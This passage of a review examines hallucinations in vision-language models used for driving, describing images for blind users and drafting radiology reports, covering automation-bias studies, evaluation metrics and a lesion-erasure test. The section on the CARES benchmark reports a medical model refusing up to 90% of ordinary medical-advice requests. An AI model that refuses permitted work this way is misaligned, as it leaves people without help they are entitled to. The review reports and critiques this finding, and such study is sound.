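Small open models show related problems in newer tests. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six of them yes-or-no questions such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. In the bad-weather part of the test, PaliGemma and SmolVLM were both right 66.7% of the time. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the correct answer was yes (67.8%) or no (65.8%), but SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" cases right and only 43.8% of the "yes" cases. If "yes" means that a hazard is present, SmolVLM would miss more than half of the hazards despite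 matching PaliGemma's overall accuracy. "Yes" is not always the cautious answer, so the effect on safety has to be assessed for each question.

Gangisetty and colleagues also used counterfactual images, which are copies with one thing changed. They added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and counted how often a model's answer changed. The rate ranged from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. They take the low rates as a sign that the models rely only weakly on the image. That is plausible for Moondream, which also tended to answer yes whatever the scene showed. But there is no ideal rate to compare these figures with, because some answers should stay the same in fog and a changed answer can be wrong.

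A car could hand over control when its model is unsure, provided that the model's confidence indicates whether its answers are right. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether it does in five models with up to 10 billion parameters, using clean images and images affected by glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. They calculated an AUROC for confidence, which is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. On questions drawn from French driving theory tests, it was between 49% and 57% even with clean images, hardly better than chance.

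Confidence was more useful on a second set of questions about objects and their positions, but damage to the images made it less useful in most models. DriveFusionQA, a model made for driving, became slightly more accurate under every kind of damage (from 35.3% to between 36.3% and 37.7%), while its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Glare sharply reduced accuracy in other models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which fell from 42.1% to 29.5%. These newer models therefore seem to depend on the image for at least some questions, but their confidence would be a poor signal for deciding when to hand over control.

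Researchers have begun to use preference training in driving, but there is no solid evidence that it reduces hallucinations about the road. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses guidance from a vision-language model to fine-tune driving towards preferred behaviour, which is a different goal from describing a scene accurately. For example, a car could learn to keep a more comfortable distance without becoming better at recognising a pedestrian in fog.

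### Help for blind people

Blind and low-vision people use image-description apps to read labels, find objects and learn what is around them. The harm an error can cause and the time available to correct it vary with the question. A wrong description of a shirt may cause some embarrassment, while a wrong reading of a medicine label could cause poisoning. A user at home may have all day to ask again, but a user at the edge of a road may have only seconds. Errors are especially hard to catch in this use because the person who relies on the description can't compare it with the picture.

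*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind and low-vision participants used a prototype to identify common foods, such as drinks, crisps and cans. They noticed only half of its recognition errors, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the products had similar shapes and sizes. Users can tell by touch when the prototype mistakes a can for a bag of crisps, but not when it mistakes one can for another.

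More fluent models may make users less suspicious. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision participants kept diaries while using an app based on GPT-4o. They trusted it more than an older captioning model. It was accurate at describing images, but its accuracy varied considerably between situations. It did worst on follow-up questions, which people need for more complex tasks. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may make fewer errors, but a user who can't see the picture will still have trouble recognising the errors that remain.

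Blind people check image descriptions by comparing several apps, using their other senses or asking someone who can see. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) tested a more systematic version of the first method, in which users receive several differing descriptions of the same image. Participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than with a single description. They also considered the descriptions less reliable overall, so some of the gain could come from general suspicion. A user who doubted everything would catch every error but also reject every correct statement. Comparing descriptions also can't expose an error that all of them share.

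These limits also affect preference training, because blind users can judge whether a description is clear and useful but often not whether it is true. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) found that they strongly favoured a short overview followed by details. The study did not collect large numbers of judgements in real time, partly because doing so could have endangered participants. A model trained only on such preferences could learn to present hallucinations in the format users prefer, so someone or something else has to check the facts.

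*PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check. It uses questions that blind people had asked about videos of their surroundings. Two AI models assessed and rewrote the reference answers, and four reviewers then compared the results with the videos. In the last stage of training, the model produces several answers to each question, and a reward favours correct answers first and helpful wording second. The complete method raised accuracy by 4.12%, 4.30% and 0.83% on three models and shortened answers by up to 50.8%. These results are encouraging, but they reflect the combined effect of the reward stage, fine-tuning and a change in prompts. Shorter answers also contain fewer statements that could be false.

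In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run on a phone. They first fine-tuned it on a larger model's descriptions, then used a rule-based reward. A warning that also appears in the reference description adds 0.40 points, a missing one subtracts 0.30 and an unnecessary one subtracts 0.10. Omitting a needed warning therefore scores 0.70 lower than giving it, a difference seven times the penalty for an unnecessary warning. By the earlier formula, the model should warn whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds 1 / (7 + 1), or 12.5%. This is a sensible way to penalize the two errors unequally in training, provided that the reference descriptions are right about the hazards.

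Two other parts of the reward, however, do not check whether a description is true. The rule labelled "hallucination" subtracts 0.20 for phrases such as "appears to be" and "I cannot", which discourages the model from expressing doubt. The complete training raised the model's score for spatial description from 3.21 to 3.83 out of 10, as judged by a language model. But each direction word, such as "left" or "right", earns 0.08 points up to a limit, whether or not the object is on that side. The final model also took 27 seconds to describe one frame on a mid-range phone, long enough for a person to walk more than 30 metres at normal speed.

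## Whether a reviewing doctor catches the error

When a model drafts a radiology report, a radiologist still reads, corrects and signs it, much as a senior doctor does with a trainee's report. This review should keep an invented fracture from reaching the patient if the radiologist examines the image independently of the draft, notices where the two differ and has time to fix the text.

Some errors are easier to catch than others. If a draft says "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged since the prior study" but the effusion is on the left, a radiologist with the X-ray open would probably notice. To check "unchanged", they would also have to look for an earlier X-ray. If the draft left out a finding, nothing in it would prompt them to look for it.

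### Readers who see a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, which rates how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

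A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Some marks pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. The table shows how experience affected the results of both studies.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI mark |
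|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both cases, but it fully protected readers only against the false aneurysm marks. A mark shows the reader exactly where to look, so an expert can quickly dismiss a false one. Each percentage for the aneurysm scans also comes from only 30 readings, so the very experienced readers may have been more susceptible to false marks than they appear.

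The mammogram figures somewhat overstate the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product that a hospital would buy.

For *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session the radiologists worked alone, and in the other three they saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" from a supposed AI program. A researcher had chosen the verdicts and made 12 of them wrong.

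Four of the wrong verdicts called an X-ray with cancer normal. On these X-rays, the radiologists missed 2.7% of cancers when working alone and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the AI verdict. The other eight called a cancer-free X-ray abnormal, and the rate of unnecessary follow-up rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% with it. The high starting rate suggests that these X-rays looked suspicious anyway. When the verdict was right, the radiologists did better with AI than without it. The analysis includes only five radiologists, so each miss rate is based on 20 readings, but the direction of the effect matches an older mammography study that Bernstein and colleagues cite. In that study, readers caught the cancers that the computer had missed in 46% of readings without computer assistance and 21% with it.

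The miss rate also fell from 33.0% when radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file to 20.7% when the program also drew a box around suspicious areas. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of that improvement. Unnecessary follow-up was slightly more common when radiologists expected the hospital to keep the AI result (86.0%) than when they expected the hospital to delete it (80.5%). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on record. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed making doctors feel accountable for their own decisions to reduce automation bias. That could backfire if doctors mainly fear having to explain why they overruled the software.

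Doctors don't always form their own opinion before considering the AI's, which can make its errors harder to catch. The most direct evidence is a mammography study covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI wrongly cleared a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also made fewer fixations and had shorter gazes on these cases, so they may never have properly searched for some of the cancers they missed.

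AI can also make doctors more confident without making them re-examine the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

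Doctors also defer to other people, so comparing the model's report to a trainee's doesn't remove the problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. But a senior doctor can learn which trainees make which mistakes, which is probably harder to do with a model whose developer keeps updating it.

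### Trials of drafted reports

A report is much more complex than a category or a box. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text could worsen automation bias, but none of the studies it reviews tested this directly.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in draft reports. One radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, editing a draft for half of their reports and a standard template for a normal scan for the rest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the findings in the original reports and added one to three errors in half of the cases. The drafts cut the median reporting time by 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

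Those averages correspond to 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. If about 15 of the 30 drafts had planted errors, the readers started with at least 15 planted errors, but the reports they signed contained only 8 clinically significant errors of any kind. They probably corrected many of the planted errors, although some may have been too minor to count as clinically significant.

This result is more reassuring about time than about safety. Half of the drafts gave the original radiologist's findings without any planted errors, which would have helped the readers and could have offset harm from the other half. Acosta and colleagues found no significant difference when they analysed the drafts with errors separately, but they had so few reports that they could have detected only a very large difference. The reporting software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not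 it was real. The highlighting may have helped the readers catch invented findings, but it couldn't mark omitted ones. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which develops drafting software.

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied a model's draft X-ray reports in routine care at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. They compared 11,980 reports that radiologists had written from the drafts with 11,980 earlier reports by the same radiologists. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as drafts. The two groups did not differ in clinical accuracy, omissions or extraneous content.

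The radiologists clearly read the drafts before signing them. For chest X-rays, the median number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length, and for other X-rays it was 63%, although many changes may have been stylistic. It's hard to tell how many dangerous errors they missed. Only 400 of the rated reports had begun as drafts, so if drafting added one serious error in every 200 reports, the sample would contain about two. Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, which radiologists add to correct a signed report, and found 16 before the drafts and 17 with them, but radiologists add one only if somebody notices the error. The study was not randomised, and it doesn't report how many wrong drafts radiologists corrected or let through.

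Drafts may help less experienced doctors more. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's images, one with an AI draft and one without. The average quality score was 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without. A senior radiologist then revised both reports, which gave patients more protection than a junior doctor's review alone would have. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which drafts of chest X-ray reports raised sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) from 84.3% to 90.8% and cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. That study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

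### How often the doctor has to catch a bad draft

Drafts can improve reports on average even if doctors overlook many of the errors in them. Let d be the share of drafts that contain an error, c the share of these that the doctor corrects, and u the share of reports with an error when the doctor works without a draft. If the doctor never spoils a correct draft, drafting reduces the error rate when

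d × (1 − c) < u, or equivalently c > 1 − u/d

The catch rate a doctor needs depends heavily on how good the drafts are. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) from Harrison.ai, an AI company, states that evaluators found drafts from the company's earlier model clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations and radiologists' reports in 79.6%. If every unacceptable report counts as an error, d is 34.6% and u is 20.4%, so a doctor would have to fix at least 41% of the bad drafts to match their unaided work. Among the mammogram readers, only the very experienced did that well when the suggestion was wrong, though their task was different.

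In a larger chest X-ray study, evaluators accepted AI reports in 70.5% of ratings and radiologists' reports in 73.3%, according to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. Correcting about 10% of the rejected AI reports would be enough to match the radiologists' acceptance rate.

The most favourable figures come from a company that makes such models, which published them in a press release rather than a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the US radiology group Radiology Partners, announced preliminary results from an internal study of 237,905 X-ray and CT exams. Radiologists had originally read the exams without AI, and vision-language models from Mosaic's laboratory, Cognita, then drafted new reports. Panels of radiologists reviewed a random subset of cases in which the draft,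 the original report or both had flagged a finding. They did not know which source each finding came from.

The panels confirmed additional findings in the drafts for all 50 conditions, about 40% more on average and 46.5% more for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. These percentages are presumably relative to the number of findings in the original reports, since one reached 109.6%. The panels considered 91.2% of the chest X-ray drafts error-free, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. So d is 8.8% and u is 17.0%, which means a radiologist who signed every draft unread would sign fewer reports with errors than one who worked alone.

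That conclusion needs independent confirmation. The panels saw only cases in which someone or something had flagged a finding, so they could not count findings that both the model and the radiologist had missed. Mosaic Clinical Technologies doesn't say how many findings in the original reports were missing from the drafts. The chest X-ray figures treat all errors alike, but a few misses can outweigh many false claims, as the calculation for collapsed lungs showed.

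Mosaic reports that 3.7% of drafts for X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the original reports. Its models draft reports for more than 37,000 exams a day. If the 3.7% rate held for all of these exams, radiologists would have to catch nearly 1,400 drafts with such errors a day. Mosaic's announcement gives no figure for how many they catch.

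Harrison.ai also claims that its drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 types of finding (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This is another vendor's internal result. If it holds up, the model and the doctor often make different mistakes, so combining them is useful. But the patient benefits only if the doctor accepts the additional finding. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether people and AI reliably catch each other's errors. It warns that doctors may rely too much on AI or reject its correct advice.

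### Time to check

Hospitals want drafts largely because radiologists are short of time, and the same shortage makes careful checking less likely. According to the introduction to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, senior radiologists in Chinese tertiary hospitals review an average of more than 100 reports a day, and even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but clinically important errors when they check reports.

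In the prospective study *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, AI drafts cut the median time to produce a report from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal chest X-rays. Twelve seconds may still be enough for a proper look, because radiologists can read a normal chest X-ray very quickly. According to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, radiologists in another study, of 18,680 chest X-rays, took 13.1 seconds without AI and 10.8 seconds with it on the X-rays that the AI rated normal. The time for X-rays with findings barely changed (18.4 and 18.6 seconds). The time saved therefore came from images in which the AI had found nothing, which are the ones that need a careful search if the AI has missed something.

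Drafts can also save time that matters to patients. Huang and colleagues ran a program that searched the model's drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs and generated alerts, which doctors did not see. Alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department sent a patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapse, and called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented the discharge.

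The program found 24 of the 33 cases that met its criteria. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the collapse as small, suspected or uncertain, but the model's draft reported no significant pneumothorax. A doctor starting from such a draft would have to rely on a faint sign to contradict a confident sentence.

### Drafting systems in use

Drafting systems are already in clinical use, although several of the best-known ones are not authorised for sale in the United States. Three have a Breakthrough Device Designation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which speeds up review but doesn't clear a product for the market. Cognita's chest X-ray model received it in March 2026, Aidoc's First Read in June and Harrison.ai's drafting software in November. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 16% of devices with this designation have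 received marketing authorisation.

A company usually obtains 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that DeepHealth received this clearance in September 2026 for a chest X-ray product built on a broadly trained model. The product detects and locates four categories of suspected abnormality, such as nodules and collapsed lungs. This task is narrower than writing a report, and a radiologist can check each location against the image.

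Hospitals can use AI-drafted reports before a product reaches the market. Northwestern developed its own model, and Radiology Partners uses Cognita's models under a research protocol. By 22 October 2026, Cognita's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams, including 1.7 million CT scans, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies.

In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that its a2z-Drafter had been certified under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. The software checks CT scans for 182 findings, and a hospital's reporting system can turn the resulting list into draft text. A list probably leaves less room than free text for stock phrases such as "unchanged since the prior study", but it can still include a finding that isn't on the scan. The product is not cleared in the United States.

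Regulators and vendors recognise the risk of over-reliance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. Aidoc (2026) lists automation bias among the known risks of AI-drafted reports. To detect over-reliance, Mosaic Clinical Technologies monitors how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings. A high rate of unchanged findings could mean either that the drafts are good or that the radiologists are not checking them. A second radiologist could check which is true by reading a random sample of the same images without seeing the drafts.

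## What trustworthiness requires and what a low hallucination rate can hide

Trustworthiness is the degree to which reliance on a model is warranted in a given use. How much people trust a model doesn't change how reliable it is. Radiologists who sign most AI drafts unchanged evidently trust the model, but they may be wrong to. Mammogram readers who followed wrong suggestions from a simulated product trusted it too much, while a radiologist who deletes a correct finding because earlier drafts were poor trusts the model too little.

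Trustworthiness also differs from accuracy. In the example of 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which show a collapsed lung, a program that always answers "no collapsed lung" is right 98% of the time and never reports a collapse that isn't there. But it shouldn't be relied on to find collapsed lungs, because it misses all 20.

### Five dimensions and calibration

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CARES*, divided trustworthiness into five dimensions and built a benchmark for medical models around them, with about 41,000 questions on 18,000 images:

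- Trustfulness: the model gives factual answers and recognises when an answer may be wrong.
- Fairness: it is about equally accurate for patients of different ages, sexes and races.
- Safety: it resists requests to hide or exaggerate a disease, avoids abusive language and doesn't refuse questions that it could answer.
- Privacy: it doesn't disclose personal details such as a social security number.
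- Robustness: it copes with noisy images and unfamiliar types of image, if necessary by declining to answer.

The benchmark covers hallucination mainly under trustfulness, but models also hallucinate in its other tests. When Xia and colleagues asked four medical models for private details such as a patient's marital status, which no X-ray shows, the models almost never refused. LLaVA-Med's answers about marital status were right only 16% of the time, so it was mostly making them up. In the robustness test, heavy noise on chest X-rays cut MedVInT's accuracy by 19 percentage points, yet the model never declined to answer.

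A model can also do well on one dimension by doing badly on another. LLaVA-Med resisted harmful requests better than the other medical models, but it refused up to 90% of ordinary requests for medical advice. A model that refuses to answer makes few false statements, so it can have a low hallucination rate and still be of little use. The tested models all date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are no guide to current models.

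Trustworthiness depends partly on calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 X-rays an 80% chance of showing an effusion, about 80 of them show one. Calibration alone isn't enough. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, a model that gives all 1,000 a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help a doctor find those 20.

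Xia and colleagues used a cruder test. After each answer, they asked the model whether it was sure, and counted how often it said it was sure of a wrong answer. On average, this happened on 38% of questions for LLaVA-Med and 17% for Qwen-VL-Chat, a general model. But a model that always said it was unsure would score a perfect 0%, so the figure needs to be read alongside how often the model answered correctly and said it was sure.

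### False mentions and missing objects

For descriptions of everyday photographs, researchers often use CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program finds the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with the labels for the photograph. One version, CHAIRi, is the share of mentions that are wrong:

CHAIRi = mentions of objects that are not in the image / all mentions of objects

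Object recall is a measure of coverage:

recall = objects in the image that the caption names / all labelled objects in the image

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a ball, a bench and a car. The caption "A dog chases a ball past a bicycle" has a CHAIRi of 1/3 and a recall of 2/4. The caption "A dog" has a perfect CHAIRi of 0, but its recall is only 1/4.

Real models show the same pattern. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general model, with four publicly available preference-trained versions of it. On 500 photographs, all four had lower CHAIRi and lower recall than the original model. RLAIF-V, the version with the lowest CHAIRi, cut it from 14.4% to 3.4%, but its recall fell from 80.5% to 68.4%. Its captions named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Caption length wouldn't have revealed this loss of coverage, because the captions were slightly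 longer than before (93 words instead of 90).

F1 is a combined score that is high only if a model names most of the objects and is usually right about them. None of the four versions improved significantly on F1, although all of them look better on CHAIRi alone. RLAIF-V's F1 rose from 76.9 to 78.7, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance.

CHAIRi also counts repeated mentions, so a model could lower its score by mentioning the same real dog several times. In Lee's test, 57–65% of object mentions repeated an object the caption had already named. If each object counts only once per caption, the original model's rate is 26.4% and RLAIF-V's is 7.4%. The improvement is still large, but both rates are about twice the CHAIRi figures.

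Yes-or-no questions test a model on particular objects, so it can't avoid errors by leaving objects out. The best-known such test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). The version Lee used has 9,000 questions in three groups, which differ in whether the absent objects they ask about are random, common, or often found with something in the picture. A model that relies on learned associations instead of the picture is most likely to fail on the third group, for example by reporting an absent fork next to a plate.

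In medicine, researchers can make such questions from existing reports, as Xia and colleagues did with the IU-Xray collection. As with the driving questions, they should report separate results for "yes" and "no" cases alongside overall accuracy. Results on yes-or-no questions may not hold for free text. In the CARES benchmark, for example, MedVInT did comparatively well on closed questions but much worse on open ones.

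### Scoring a drafted report

A report is harder to score because it contains many statements. For their benchmark of preference training, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's output with individual facts from a reference report. A fact scores 1 if the output supports it, 0.5 if the output supports part of it, 0 if the output doesn't address it and −1 if the output contradicts it. Completeness is the sum of the positive scores divided by the number of facts in the reference. Contradiction is the fraction of those facts that the output contradicts.

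Before any preference training, LLaVA-Med had a completeness of 15.8% and a contradiction score of 11.9% on chest X-ray reports. HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical model, had 21.8% and 23.1%. LLaVA-Med's contradiction score was about half as high, but its scores imply that it left more than half of the facts unaddressed, and a model can't contradict a fact it doesn't address.

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, took a different approach. They trained a language model to compare a draft with a reference report, count the findings that match and count six types of error: an invented finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier study that isn't in the reference, and a missing comparison. The score uses only clinically significant errors:

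GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0.

The table applies both methods by hand to the invented case of the small left effusion. The reference report is "Small left pleural effusion. The heart is of normal size." It contains four facts: there is an effusion, it is small, it is on the left, and the heart is of normal size.

| Draft | Completeness | Contradiction | GREEN |
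|---|---|---|---|
| "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged since the prior study." | 2/4 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% | 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33 |
| "The heart is of normal size." | 1/4 = 25% | 0% | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| "Small left pleural effusion. The heart is of normal size. Fractured rib." | 4/4 = 100% | 0% | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 |

For the original draft, the GREEN score counts the effusion as a match, the wrong side and the invented comparison as significant errors, and the missing remark about the heart as an insignificant one. A draft that leaves out the effusion altogether gets a better GREEN score and a perfect contradiction score, and is worse only in completeness. Which draft is better depends on how it is used. A doctor about to drain the fluid might be safer with no side than with the wrong one, but the omission doesn't make a patient safer if nobody notices the effusion.

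The invented rib fracture doesn't affect completeness or contradiction, because both scores check only the facts in the reference, which doesn't mention ribs. Contradiction therefore isn't a full hallucination rate, though it's easily mistaken for one. GREEN counts invented findings, but it weights every significant error equally, so a missed collapsed lung lowers the score no more than a false nodule does.

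The scores also depend on how the judging model splits and matches the text. If it treated "small left pleural effusion" as a single fact, the original draft could have a completeness of 0% and a contradiction score of 50%. Ostmeier and colleagues checked their judge against error counts from six radiologists on 200 pairs of reports. The correlation between GREEN scores and the radiologists' counts was 0.63, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 between individual radiologists. On average, two radiologists differed by 0.83 significant errors per report. GREEN therefore agrees with the radiologists about as well as they agree with each other, which is enough to compare models over many reports but not to approve a single report.

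Neither method involves looking at the image. If the radiologist who wrote the reference missed a nodule and the model found it, GREEN counts the nodule as a hallucination. GREEN also does not penalize an unsupported "unchanged" if the reference contains the same remark. Kim and colleagues reduced the second problem by having GPT-4o remove such remarks from the references.

### Why a correct "no" is weak evidence

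When a model correctly answers "no" to "Is there a polyp?" about a healthy colonoscopy image, we can't tell from that answer alone whether the model used the image or just answers "no" to most such questions.

Adding images with polyps helps, because a model that always answers "no" will fail on those. But images with and without a disease usually differ in other ways. The X-ray classifier CheXNet, for example, may have recognised some collapsed lungs by the patients' chest tubes. A stricter test shows the model an image and a counterfactual copy that lacks only the lesion. If the model's answer changes, the lesion must have affected it.

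Nobody can photograph the same bowel at the same moment with and without a polyp, so researchers have to edit the image. But a model might then answer "no" because of a blurred patch left by the edit rather than the missing polyp.

### The lesion-erasure test

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, designed a test that deals with both problems. It uses public collections of colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds, brain MRIs and other CT and MRI scans in which experts have outlined the lesions. For each image with a lesion, the test works as follows:

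1. A program widens the expert's outline by five pixels, removes everything inside it and fills the gap with artificial tissue that resembles the surroundings.
2. On a fresh copy of the image, it makes an edit of the same shape with the same software, but somewhere else, so the lesion stays intact.
3. The model gets the same question about the original image and both edited copies. It can claim the finding, deny it, refer the case to a doctor or ask for a better image.

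A model that relies on the lesion should deny the finding or refer the case when the lesion is gone, and claim it when the edit is elsewhere. Gurram measures this with the Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG), where P is the share of images:

ESG = P(deny or refer | lesion erased) − P(deny or refer | edit elsewhere)

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "absent" denies every finding in both groups, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always answers "present" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that denies a finding whenever it detects an edit scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that answers at random scores 0 on average.

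The matched edit proved useful when Gurram repeated the test on 125 cases with older software that leaves smooth patches. Gemini 4 Argon reported only 8.8% of the erased lesions as present, down from 32.8%, but it also denied more of the lesions that were still there, so its ESG barely changed (0.56 instead of 0.54). Gurram attributes this to the model recognising the patches as signs of editing.

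The ESG still depends partly on the answer threshold. The table of ten invented X-rays shows why, if the five with an effusion stand for images with the edit elsewhere and the five without one stand for erased images. The gap is 0.4 at a threshold of 0.40 or 0.80 but 0.6 at 0.50, although the scores, and therefore the discrimination, are the same. A gap near zero is a clear warning, but a small difference between two models' gaps may only reflect where each model's threshold is set. AUROC avoids this problem but requires a score for every image.

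### Results for frontier models

The main test has 507 cases, 219 with a lesion and 288 without. Gurram ran it on nine frontier models on 31 October 2026 and on several small open models separately. The second column of the table covers the original images and those edited outside the lesion, all of which still show the lesion.

| Model | Correct when the lesion is there | Claims on erased lesions | Claims on lesion-free images | ESG |
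|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
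| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (small, open) | 14.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |
| Always answers "absent" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The frontier models found most of the lesions that were present, but they also claimed to see 41.1% to 61.6% of those Gurram had erased. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would easily rank best on erased lesions alone, because it claimed to see only 5.5% of them. But it answered correctly on only 14.4% of the images that did show a lesion, so its low rate isn't evidence that it examined the images carefully. Gurram attributes the low rate to a habit of answering "absent", but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model also claimed findings on about a quarter of the lesion-free images.

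Changing the instructions or settings didn't solve the problem. Gurram tested three of the frontier models on 150 cases with a cautious prompt, worked examples, more reasoning, higher image resolution or a plain prompt without tools. The models still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of erased lesions as present. The cautious prompt lowered Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 54.4% to 44.1% but slightly raised Gemini 4 Argon's.

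How often the nine models still reported an erased lesion varied widely by image type, from 45% in colonoscopy and 60% in chest X-rays to 71% in breast ultrasound. On chest X-rays, Claude Opus 5.5 had an ESG of −0.05, meaning it denied a lesion or referred the case slightly less often when the lesion was gone than when it was there. A small model that Gurram trained on such edited images reported only 9.6% of erased lesions overall, so the task is possible.

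Gurram concludes that frontier models often answer from the question rather than the image. The table gives some reason to doubt this. If the wording of the question were the main cause, the models should have claimed findings about equally often on the erased and lesion-free images, but they did so two to five times as often on the erased ones. The two groups contain different mixes of image types, which may explain some of the difference. The erased images may also still have shown signs of disease.

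### What two doctors saw in the erased images

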